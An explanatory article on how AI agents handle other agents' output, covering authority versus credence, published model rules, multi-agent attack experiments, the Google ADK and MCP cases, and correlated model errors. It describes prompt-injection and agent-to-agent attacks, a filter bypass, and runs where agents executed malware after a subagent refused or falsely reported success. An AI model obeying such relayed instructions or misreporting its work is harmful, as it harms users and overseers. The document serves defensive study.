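# Treating the outputs of other AI agents as untrusted: isolation, provenance labels and over-trust

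## What does it mean to treat another agent's output as untrusted?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and acts on the result. More and more of what agents read comes from other agents. For example, a coding agent may split a job among several copies of itself and read their reports, and a company's purchasing agent may read offers that a supplier's agent wrote. Developers call this text "untrusted", meaning that the receiving agent is not obliged to follow instructions in it and must check its claims before acting on them. Much of the confusion about the word comes from treating these two separate conditions as one.

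### How text reaches an agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. An agent that files travel expenses, for instance, reads each receipt, submits the amount, finds that the company's system has rejected a hotel bill, and asks whether to look up the expense policy. Such an agent consists of the model, its instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment that determines which files and websites it can reach.

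The model receives one long stream of text. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, that stream is a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. A hidden marker called a role tag marks each message's role for the model. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. A program runs the tool, appends the result to the list under the tool role, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn.

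The application sets these tags, so a model cannot promote its own text to a higher role. But a tag records only the channel the text came through, not who wrote it. A message with the tool tag may contain a calculator's output, a stranger's web page or a reply from another company's agent. OpenAI describes even the user role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to show the model. Developers can also insert "assistant" messages that no model wrote.

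In larger systems, an agent called the orchestrator gives each of its subagents one part of a task, and they report back. Each report is added to the orchestrator's stream, perhaps a few lines below the user's original request.

Since everything arrives as text, a sentence phrased as a command can turn up anywhere. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model obeys it against the wishes of its principals, the people or systems whose instructions it should follow. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for a dollar. (That user is a principal too, but the dealer's instructions outrank the user's.) In an indirect injection, the text arrives through a document, a tool or another agent.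 In Anthropic's example, an agent is searching someone's inbox, and one email contains an order to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The owner of the inbox has typed nothing wrong and may never see the email.

### Authority and credence

Suppose a pump manufacturer's purchasing agent has a standing instruction from the staff to keep enough of part A, a seal, in stock. A supplier's agent writes that part B replaces part A and that the buyer must approve the order today.

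The second half of that message is an instruction. It has no authority over the agent because the supplier is not one of the agent's principals, which was settled before the message arrived. The first half is a claim, and even after refusing the instruction, the agent still has to decide how much credence to give it, meaning how strongly to believe it. The supplier's agent may well be right that part B replaces part A, since a supplier usually knows its own catalogue better than its customers do.

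An agent that correctly recognizes that the supplier has no authority over it can still mishandle the supplier's claim that part B is now the seal. It might accept the claim without checking it and buy part B, because its own staff told it to keep the seal in stock. The agent would then be following only its principals' instructions, with no order from the supplier, but the company may end up with seals that don't fit. Or the agent might disbelieve the supplier because it lacks authority, and keep trying to order a part that nobody makes any more.

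The claim that part B "replaces" part A is also ambiguous. If it means that the supplier has stopped selling part A, the supplier's word is close to conclusive. If it means that part B fits the same pump and holds the same pressure, a datasheet or an engineer is a better source, because the supplier has an interest in the answer. A single credence score for the supplier's agent would therefore be too crude. The agent receiving the claim has to consider what the supplier's agent is in a position to know about that claim.

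Principals grant authority and can limit it, and a source cannot earn it by being accurate. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, reliably shows whether code compiles, but it has no authority to decide whether a company should release that code. Conversely, the purchasing manager has authority over the agent but may be mistaken in thinking that part A is still in production. A good agent would point out the mistake rather than adopt the belief merely because it came from the manager.

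The questions of whether to believe a message and whether to follow its instructions sometimes overlap. A message might open with "this comes from your purchasing manager", and whether the rest has any authority depends on how far the agent should believe that claim. An instruction also carries information, even when the agent has no duty to follow it. "Approve today" may reflect a real price deadline or ordinary sales pressure, and either would be worth knowing.

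### The rules that developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. In the version of 21 January 2026, Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on Claude) and users. Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other people, other AI agents, and "conversational inputs" such as tool results, documents and search results. An agent negotiating for the other side is a non-principal even if it is another instance of Claude, so running on the same model gives it no authority.

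A Claude orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its subagents, and they should treat its instructions accordingly. Their outputs are conversational input and don't carry a principal's authority. If the purchasing agent had asked a subagent to read the supplier's mail, and the subagent's report ended with "approve the order today", the purchasing agent should give that line no more weight than it had in the original message. This matters because a summary can easily omit who asked for what, making a supplier's demand look like a colleague's recommendation.

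Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instruction inside a conversational input as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Both are conversational inputs with the same authority, though they differ greatly in credibility. The passage has no guidance on how credible a subagent's report is, which leaves that harder question to judgment.

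The constitution is stricter about claims of authority. By default, Claude should doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and it should be wary of text in a user's message that purports to come from the operator. Such text needs verification if it would unlock behavior that Claude would otherwise avoid, but Claude can be less wary if the text would make it more cautious than its existing instructions do. For example, Claude can follow a purported operator's request to stop swearing, because it would accept that request from the user anyway.

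OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, which assigns every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines, which context can displace. The lowest level, which has no authority, covers tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted text, images and file attachments wherever they appear. Another agent's reply that arrives as a tool result therefore has no authority by default.

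One of OpenAI's examples shows why that is only part of the answer. A developer uses a model to flag spam comments on a dog-themed blog. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a sentence telling any language model that the comment is extremely relevant and definitely not spam. The model should label it spam. OpenAI lists the example under malicious instructions, but the added sentence is a false claim, not an instruction. A classifier could follow the no-authority rule exactly and still mislabel the comment because of that claim.

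A higher-ranking source can give some authority to text that has none of its own. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a shop's customer-service model a customer's saved preferences and tells it to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would change the substance of its behaviour. The preferences ask the model to end with a thank-you line and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the line and refuse the discount, and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model fails to do either one.

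Delegation can also be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file and its AGENTS file, which holds directions for coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version clarified that relevant tool outputs may have implicit authority where that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The assistant should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the assistant should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. OpenAI also ranks sources roughly by trust: an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is likely to deserve more than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web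 page deserves none. "Trust" here refers to whether the assistant should follow a source's instructions, not whether the source is accurate.

Even explicit permission to follow another source's instructions has limits. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to carry out the security procedures on an internal company wiki, but an attacker has altered the wiki to call for switching off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask. The pump manufacturer's staff might likewise tell their agent to follow the supplier's ordering procedure. The agent could then use the supplier's text to determine which form to fill in and which delivery slots to choose from, but hardly to decide whether to buy.

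OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since. According to the release notes, the update of 18 December 2025 was mainly about users under 18, and the update of 18 August 2026 covered teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's limits, along with smaller edits. Neither notice mentions a change to the authority rules. Askell and colleagues call their own document a perpetual work in progress and expect to give more detailed guidance on systems with several agents.

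Both documents set targets for model behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. Experiments are needed to measure how well models follow such rules, and barriers outside the model exist partly because nobody can assume that models will follow them.

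### What the Agent2Agent documentation asks of developers

The constitution and the Model Spec concern how a model should treat what it reads. The documentation of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different developers find each other and hand over tasks, makes the developers of the receiving system responsible. The official sample code, a2aproject's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Samples*, warns that developers of real applications must treat any agent outside their direct control as "a potentially untrusted entity". They should handle everything such an agent sends as untrusted input, including its messages, the files and other results it produces, its task status reports, and its agent card.

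The least obvious item on that list is the card, a short public description of an agent that gives its name, its skills and the address where it accepts work. If a developer pastes those fields into a model's prompt to help it choose a partner, a malicious agent can put an injection in its own description and attack the model before the two agents have exchanged any messages.

Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies exactly how to sign cards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that a valid signature establishes that the card is intact. The developer must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The protocol also lets an agent that needs a credential or a human approval move a task to a state called "authorisation required", but no agent may treat that state in itself as permission for anything. If the supplier's agent had put the seal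 order into that state, it would have expressed "approve today" in machine-readable form, with no more authority than the sentence had.

The A2A warning applies to agents outside the developer's control, while Anthropic's rule also covers a system's own subagents. The wider rule seems sounder, because even a subagent that a company fully controls can return a report containing a wrong part number or instructions from a hostile web page.

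### What "untrusted" does not mean

An agent's output can be untrusted even when the agent is acting in good faith. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and allow for suspicion once an agent is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. The supplier's agent may be wrong about part B only because its catalogue is out of date, but the seals will leak whether the error was honest or deliberate. Its claims should therefore be checked even when there are no signs of bad faith.

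An agent can still use content that is labelled untrusted. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, not run the search, and ask whether the user meant to include that line. Refusing to process the article would protect the user's email but leave the user without a summary. Similarly, a purchasing agent that ignored suppliers would be safe from them but unable to do its job.

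Checking takes effort, and an orchestrator that redid all of its subagents' work would gain nothing by delegating. A well-established tool needs less checking because it has already been tested by years of use. When a purchase depends on a new claim, the amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A trial order of ten seals needs less evidence than an order for a year's supply. For the larger order, the purchasing agent could look up both parts in the manufacturer's datasheets, ask an engineer about any difference in pressure rating, and tell the manager that the supplier wants an answer today. If part B fits and the manager agrees, the agent orders it, possibly that same afternoon.

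## How can one agent be used to attack another?

The agents with the most useful permissions are often the hardest for an attacker to reach. An agent that can pay invoices may read only messages from other agents in the same system, while an agent that reads email from strangers may be able to do little more than write summaries. An attacker can use the agent that reads email to reach the one that pays invoices.

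Suppose the pump manufacturer splits its purchasing agent in two. A mail agent reads whatever suppliers send and writes reports, and a payment agent reads the reports and pays invoices. A fraudster posing as the seal supplier emails the company to announce a new bank account. The mail agent reports that the supplier's account has changed and gives the new number. The payment agent never sees the email, only a short report from an agent whose reports it acts on every day, and it pays the fraudster.

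The report doesn't show that the account number came from an unverified email, and the fraudster's text now comes from the mail agent, whose messages the payment agent normally acts on. Here the mail agent restated the text in its own words, but it could also have passed on the fraudster's exact words under its own name.

This works if the mail agent accepts a false statement as true and reports it, even if it never obeys an order.

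### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described this problem in computer security as the "confused deputy", a program that has a permission for one purpose and is tricked into using it for another by someone who lacks that permission. Hardy's example was a compiler that could write to a protected directory to store usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the file because it had permission to write there and no way to tell that the user did not.

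*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes how, in a system of language models, a subagent can pass on an attacker's request in a form that looks like its own trusted output. The paper also describes self-spreading prompts that appeared in 2024. Lee and Tiwari wrote an injection that copies itself from agent to agent, and Cohen and colleagues sent a similar one through a simulated company's email assistants.

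Language models make the confused deputy problem harder to contain. Hardy's user confused the compiler through a file name, which a programmer could have learned to check. A payment agent reads ordinary prose, so the harmful input could be in any sentence.

### Do models obey other agents more readily?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs: Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Putting the malicious text directly into the conversation worked against 94.4% of the models. Hiding it in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question worked against 83.3%. In the third test, an agent that answered questions about documents read the poisoned file and passed the command to another agent, which could run commands in a terminal. This worked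 against all 18 models.

Those percentages are the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts worked, so a model compromised once counts the same as one compromised every time.

Their detailed results cover every combination of two wordings and three versions of the command, which makes six combinations for each model and 108 for each test. The malware ran in 80 of the 108 combinations (74%) in the direct test, 63 (58%) in the document test and 88 (81%) in the peer test. By that count, the peer route was only slightly more effective than direct injection, and just three of the 18 models ran the malware in all six of their peer combinations.

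The difference was large for the more cautious models, though. Llama 4 never ran the malware in the direct or document tests but ran it in four of the six peer combinations. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it in one of six combinations in both the direct and document tests, and in four of six with a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro never ran it in the document tests but did so in five of the six peer combinations. The overall gap is small partly because models such as GPT-4o-mini ran the malware in every combination of every test, so their rate could not rise with a peer.

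(An earlier version of the paper, with 17 models, gave much lower figures of 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%, and one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, resisted all three routes. That version describes a single malicious command, and the later one gave each model more chances to fail, which probably explains much of the rise.)

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security rules depending on who makes a request, and that they treat other agents as trustworthy. But the receiving agent in the peer test may have run another agent's command largely because that was the job it was given. It had a terminal, and its system prompt described other agents as invoking it "to complete specific operations". The prompt also included an instruction to work securely, as did the prompts in the other tests. Under Anthropic's rules, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its subagents, so the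 calling agent could reasonably be considered the receiver's principal.

Lupinacci and colleagues do not report which role tag the peer's message carried. If it was the user tag, a natural choice for a delegated task, only that line in the receiver's system prompt suggested that the sender was not a person.

The wording also changed. In the direct and document tests, the command came with conspicuous demands that the agent run it at once. In the peer test, the receiver could get the bare command. Because the sender, system prompt and wording all changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the sender. A cleaner test would keep the agent, system prompt and bare command the same, and vary only whether the command came from a person or an agent.

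Even if the more ordinary explanation is right, the receiving agent should have refused. No principal has the authority to order hidden malware installed, and a command that decodes an opaque block of text and runs the result in the background should look suspicious whoever sends it. But the calling agent's earlier failure seems more basic. It took a command from a document that nobody had vouched for and issued it as its own request, so the receiver could not see where the command had come from. The user probably would not have noticed anything wrong either, because in most combinations the system still gave the expected answer.

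The peer attack failed when Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that could only ping an address (check whether a computer on the network responds). In one of their logs, a model added the malicious command after the address it was supposed to ping. In that case the model was evidently still trying to run the command, and the attack failed because the tool was narrower.

### When a subagent refuses and the system carries on

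Triedman and colleagues attacked systems of agents mainly through false reports. They tested three open-source frameworks for building these systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models from 2024.

In the simplest example, a user asks the system to show what is in a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds a fake error message stating that the file can be read only by running it as a program. The agent reports the error, and the orchestrator asks a code-running agent to run the file so that the user can see its contents. The program then gives the attacker control of the computer. In the main experiment, the user asked about a web page instead. The page led the AutoGen and MetaGPT systems to download and open a similar file, and led the Crew AI system to download and run a program directly.

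As with OpenAI's spam comment, false information can be enough for the attack to work. The orchestrator already has a goal from its user, and the attacker misleads it about how to reach that goal. The fake errors also contained instructions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the false information from the effect of the instructions.

Triedman and colleagues ran each combination of framework and model 60 times, using two phrasings of the user's request and three styles of error. The table gives the share of runs in which the malicious web page led the system to run the attacker's code.

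| Framework and way of choosing the next agent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger (Magentic-One) | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger (Selector) | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order (Round-Robin) | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
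| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages between 45% and 64%, which don't quite fit these figures. Their average for AutoGen's fixed order is 58%, which is lower than the rate for any of the four models in that row. They seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for local files. The AutoGen averages calculated from the table are about 67%, 70% and 77%.

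AutoGen's fixed-order system was no safer than the other two, although it has no orchestrator to decide which agent to call next. Its agents take turns and read part of what the others have done. Bad decisions by an orchestrator therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The same systems behaved very differently when the user openly asked them to open a connection of the kind the attacker wanted. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran the code, while GPT-4o-mini ran it in 6% of cases. The two Gemini models never refused and ran it in about 40%. Older styles of indirect injection almost never worked. Yet GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of cases when doing so looked like a step towards reading a web page. This contrast is better evidence than the peer test for a weakness in the system as a whole, but it doesn't prove that agents trust other agents too much, because the open request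 named the harmful act while the web page disguised it as troubleshooting. A model that is good at spotting harmful requests can still miss a harmful step in an innocent task.

Some runs continued even after an agent refused or recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment saying it was dangerous and should not be executed, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings inside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In another, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It tested its approach on a dummy file, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, then returned to the real one and ran it.

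Triedman and colleagues present these individual runs as examples, not as a measured rate. The cause is clear, though. A good orchestrator tries another way when a subagent fails, which is how it gets past missing files and broken web pages. Unless the subagent says clearly that nobody should do the task, its refusal looks like one more obstacle. The warnings in the Crew AI runs didn't help, partly because they were in the code, while the orchestrator acted on the status report.

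When asked only to describe a harmless file, one AutoGen system did so, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

### The Google Agent Development Kit case

Unlike those laboratory experiments, a case from the summer of 2026 involved agents that Google was using on a public project. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two flaws that Lisichkin and colleagues at Pillar Security found in the GitHub repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, which developers use to build their own agents. Anyone can propose a change to the code (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue), and the project's maintainers decide what to accept.

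Google's developers had set up a triage agent to read new pull requests from the public. It could only view, label and comment on them. A separate agent, built on Google's Gemini, took instructions through comments. When a comment began with that agent's name, a dispatching program passed the rest of the text to it as a prompt. The dispatcher was supposed to act only on comments from members, collaborators and authors.

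The triage agent posted its comments from adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, rather than from one of the special identities GitHub offers for automated programs. If a stranger could induce the triage agent to start a comment with the Gemini agent's name, the dispatcher would treat the comment as a request from a collaborator. The dispatcher would correctly identify the account that posted the comment, but it had no way to check who had prompted it.

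Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the project, with his own accounts. At first the triage agent ignored his injected request, apparently because its system prompt required it to follow the project's contributor guidelines. He then rewrote the request so that posting the comment looked like a routine step under those guidelines, and the agent posted it. The dispatcher started the Gemini agent, which replied with a list of its tools, including one for running arbitrary commands. Google's developers had apparently meant to limit the agent to certain GitHub functions, but their settings had left the other tools available.

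With that tool, an attacker could steal the credential that the Gemini agent's job used. The credential did not allow changes to the repository's code, but it did allow its holder to edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin planned a forgery in which an attacker would first earn trust with useful contributions, then open a pull request that mixed a real fix with malicious code. Once a collaborator had asked a maintainer to review it, the attacker would use a separate pull request to set off the chain. With the stolen credential, the attacker would rewrite the collaborator's comment to say that the change looked good and that an automated check was under way. The attacker would then post an approving review from GitHub's automation account, withdraw the request for a human review and change the labels to match, so that the final target, a person, would see a record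 of checks that never happened.

Lisichkin reported the flaw on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. Google later made the repository more secure and gave the report an honourable mention, but paid no reward. Its panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, and that the programme does not pay for software supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving someone. That is consistent with the programme's rules, but a human check gives less protection when the attacker can forge the records the human relies on.

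The flaw came back over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, when the project added two more automated jobs. One had an agent analyse issues and pull requests from outsiders and post comments from the adk-bot account. The other had an agent write code to fix an issue after a trusted person had posted a particular command. A stranger could write an issue that led the first agent to post that command, which would pass the check because adk-bot was a collaborator.

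This time the privileged agent could have leaked more, because its job had access to adk-bot's long-lived credential and to a key for a Google Cloud project. The main safeguard was a filter that let the agent run only two programs, Git and GitHub's command-line tool, and blocked certain characters in the commands. But Git can start other programs, and the filter did not inspect files that the agent wrote. The permitted programs also ran with adk-bot's credential already loaded, so an attacker could misuse them without evading the filter. Lisichkin's video shows the whole attack, from a hostile issue to the theft of the credential.

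Lisichkin reported this flaw on 5 June. By 2 July the project had removed the affected jobs, but adk-bot's credential still had broad permissions. Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. It considered the impact limited because code from the repository is also imported and reviewed internally before it reaches Google's own codebase. Google had not decided on a reward for this report when Lisichkin published his account on 3 August.

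Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaws were in production, but for the first of them he demonstrated one agent being used to attack the other only in the replica. Another researcher had already made the triage agent print a harmless test phrase on the live repository, which shows that injection worked there but not that anyone used it to reach the Gemini agent. Lisichkin also couldn't tell from outside how much a thief could have done with the adk-bot credential. Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a project that it used only for managing GitHub. Nobody showed malicious code reaching the toolkit that developers download.

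Lisichkin points out that most of the components were reasonable on their own. It makes sense to have one agent sort public submissions and to reserve a more powerful one for maintainers. The mistake was to let the public agent use an account that the other system treated as a maintainer's colleague. He recommends giving agents their own identities with narrow permissions, and requiring a form of approval that an injection cannot forge before one agent can start a more privileged one.

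### Infection through tool connections

In October 2026 the technology press reported a wider version of the same weakness under the headline *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP links"; Antipov, 2026). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP servers are the programs that provide those tools.

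These reports are based on *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May. Antipov attributes the idea to the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Many companies run MCP alongside the Agent2Agent protocol, but according to the preprint, the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. An attacker can enter through one protocol and use the trust between components to reach something available only through the other.

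*Protocol Pivoting* describes three ways to use one agent to attack another. An attacker who gets in through a tool connection can exploit the trust that agents place in delegated tasks. In reverse, a malicious agent can impersonate a legitimate one to reach its tools. Finally, text that arrives through one protocol can change what an agent does through the other. Every component may be doing its normal job, as Google's dispatcher was when it passed on a comment from adk-bot.

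Researchers had shown a related weakness, which did not involve a second agent, in April 2025. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts how the security company Invariant Labs built a malicious MCP server that offered a harmless tool for random facts. The server later changed the tool's description, which the model reads, and the new text altered how the agent used a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker.

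The October reports also describe real flaws that companies have since fixed. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Mohiuddin's account that Google, JPMorgan, the company Weaviate, the French government body DINUM and an Indonesian city all had a server-side request forgery flaw. Such a flaw lets an attacker make a server contact an address on the attacker's behalf, possibly one inside a private network. According to Antipov, Google gave its case a severity score of 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0 of its MCP Toolbox. A different flaw, in a server from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7.

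Request forgery is much older than language models, and the fixes don't show that an infection has spread between agents outside a demonstration. Request forgery matters for agents because a server may accept requests from a company's own agents while rejecting those from strangers, so a stranger who manipulates an agent can get requests accepted. Developers also have little to hold them to a common standard. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a proposal that Mohiuddin drafted in June, notes that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements.

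### How common are these attacks?

Attempts at prompt injection are increasing. SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many indirect injections in May as in March, approaching 1% of all prompts it observed. However, the figure counts detections rather than successful attacks, and it does not separate out attacks that pass from one agent to another.

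The public record of criminals using one agent to attack another is thin, and neither Lisichkin nor Antipov documents a case. Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's prompt injection attempts against the agents on its repository, so outsiders were already testing them, but he reports no theft or victim. Antipov describes attack chains that a researcher demonstrated. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a victim whose payment agent acted on a forged note from another agent might discover only that a payment went to the wrong account.

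Incident databases also need careful reading. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classifies the Google case as an incident on the grounds that the harm was "not merely potential". Its only support for this is that researchers demonstrated the attack. According to a label on the entry, an AI wrote the explanation.

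## How much should a model believe another model, and how much does it?

An agent's report can be wrong even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a subagent whether part B fits the company's pumps, and the subagent says it does. The subagent may have misread the datasheet, or it may have read it correctly but not been told that half of the pumps carry hot oil. If the answer came from the supplier's agent instead, it could be biased, because that agent works for a company that wants to sell part B.

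An agent can also misreport its own work, for instance by saying that it compared two datasheets when it opened only one. An orchestrator that reads only the report cannot detect this.

The subagent may also have made a mistake that the purchasing agent would make, because both run on the same model or on models with similar training. Such errors are the hardest to catch, since a purchasing agent that looked into the question independently would reach the same wrong answer and take the match as confirmation.

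### What is agreement worth?

Suppose the purchasing agent asks two other agents whether part B fits: a mail agent, which searches old correspondence, and a catalogue agent, which searches product listings. Each is right with probability 0.8, whichever answer is true, and the purchasing agent initially considers yes and no equally likely. If the mail agent answers yes, the purchasing agent should be 80% confident that the part fits. The catalogue agent then also answers yes.

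If the two agents' errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong agents give the same answer, so the agents agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. The catalogue agent's matching answer has therefore raised the purchasing agent's confidence from 80% to 94%.

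Now suppose that with probability 0.6 the catalogue agent repeats what the mail agent said, and otherwise works out its own answer. It is still right 80% of the time, so its track record would not reveal the copying. The probability that both are right is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.736, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.136. They agree in 0.872 of cases, so the probability that they are right when they agree is 0.736 / 0.872 = 0.84, and their agreement should raise confidence by only four percentage points.

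Copying also makes the catalogue agent a worse check on the mail agent. The mail agent is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. An independent agent would disagree with it in 16 of those, while the copying one disagrees in about 6. When the two disagree, the purchasing agent can tell that somebody should check the datasheet, but not which agent is right. If their track records are equal, each is equally likely to be right.

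The catalogue agent need not literally copy anything. The same arithmetic applies if both agents rely on one outdated listing, or if their training left them with the same misconception. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

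Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If both error rates are 0.2 and the correlation is 0.6, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, the same as in the copying example.

Agreement between two agents is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two wrong agents may choose different wrong answers. With four options and independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, agreement between the mail and catalogue agents would justify 98% confidence in their answer.

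### How correlated are real models' errors?

When two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. For a set of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement also varied with the models compared. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

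Published estimates of the correlation in the formula range from about 0.25 to 0.46. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.25 among 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judging whether claims were true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found averages of 0.33 to 0.39 among nine models from seven developers on three tests of everyday inference. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 0.38 on a hard test and 0.46 on a mixture of easier ones, for 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their correlation is in this range, they are 86% to 89% likely to be right when they agree, which is about midway between the two worked examples.

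Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli calculates that k judges with an average error correlation of φ carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2, and an unlimited number would count as about 2.6. On one of the tests, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. If the judges' errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been right. The panel's majority verdict was 72.0% accurate on that test, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On the other two tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

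An answer counts as "right" here if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. However, the human annotators were less alike, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same measure.

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checking model from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time against 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did so slightly more often than same-family pairs. This is because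 two models that are often wrong will often be wrong together, even if their errors are uncorrelated. Choosing a more accurate checker shrinks both terms of the formula, while choosing one that is merely different shrinks only the correlation term.

Asking the same model again is weaker still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers matched, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. When it reasoned step by step, 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong. Current models would do much better on these questions, but a model that repeats a misconception 50 times will still look certain.

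Shared errors also distort reviews, which matters when an orchestrator grades its subagents. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was incorrect.

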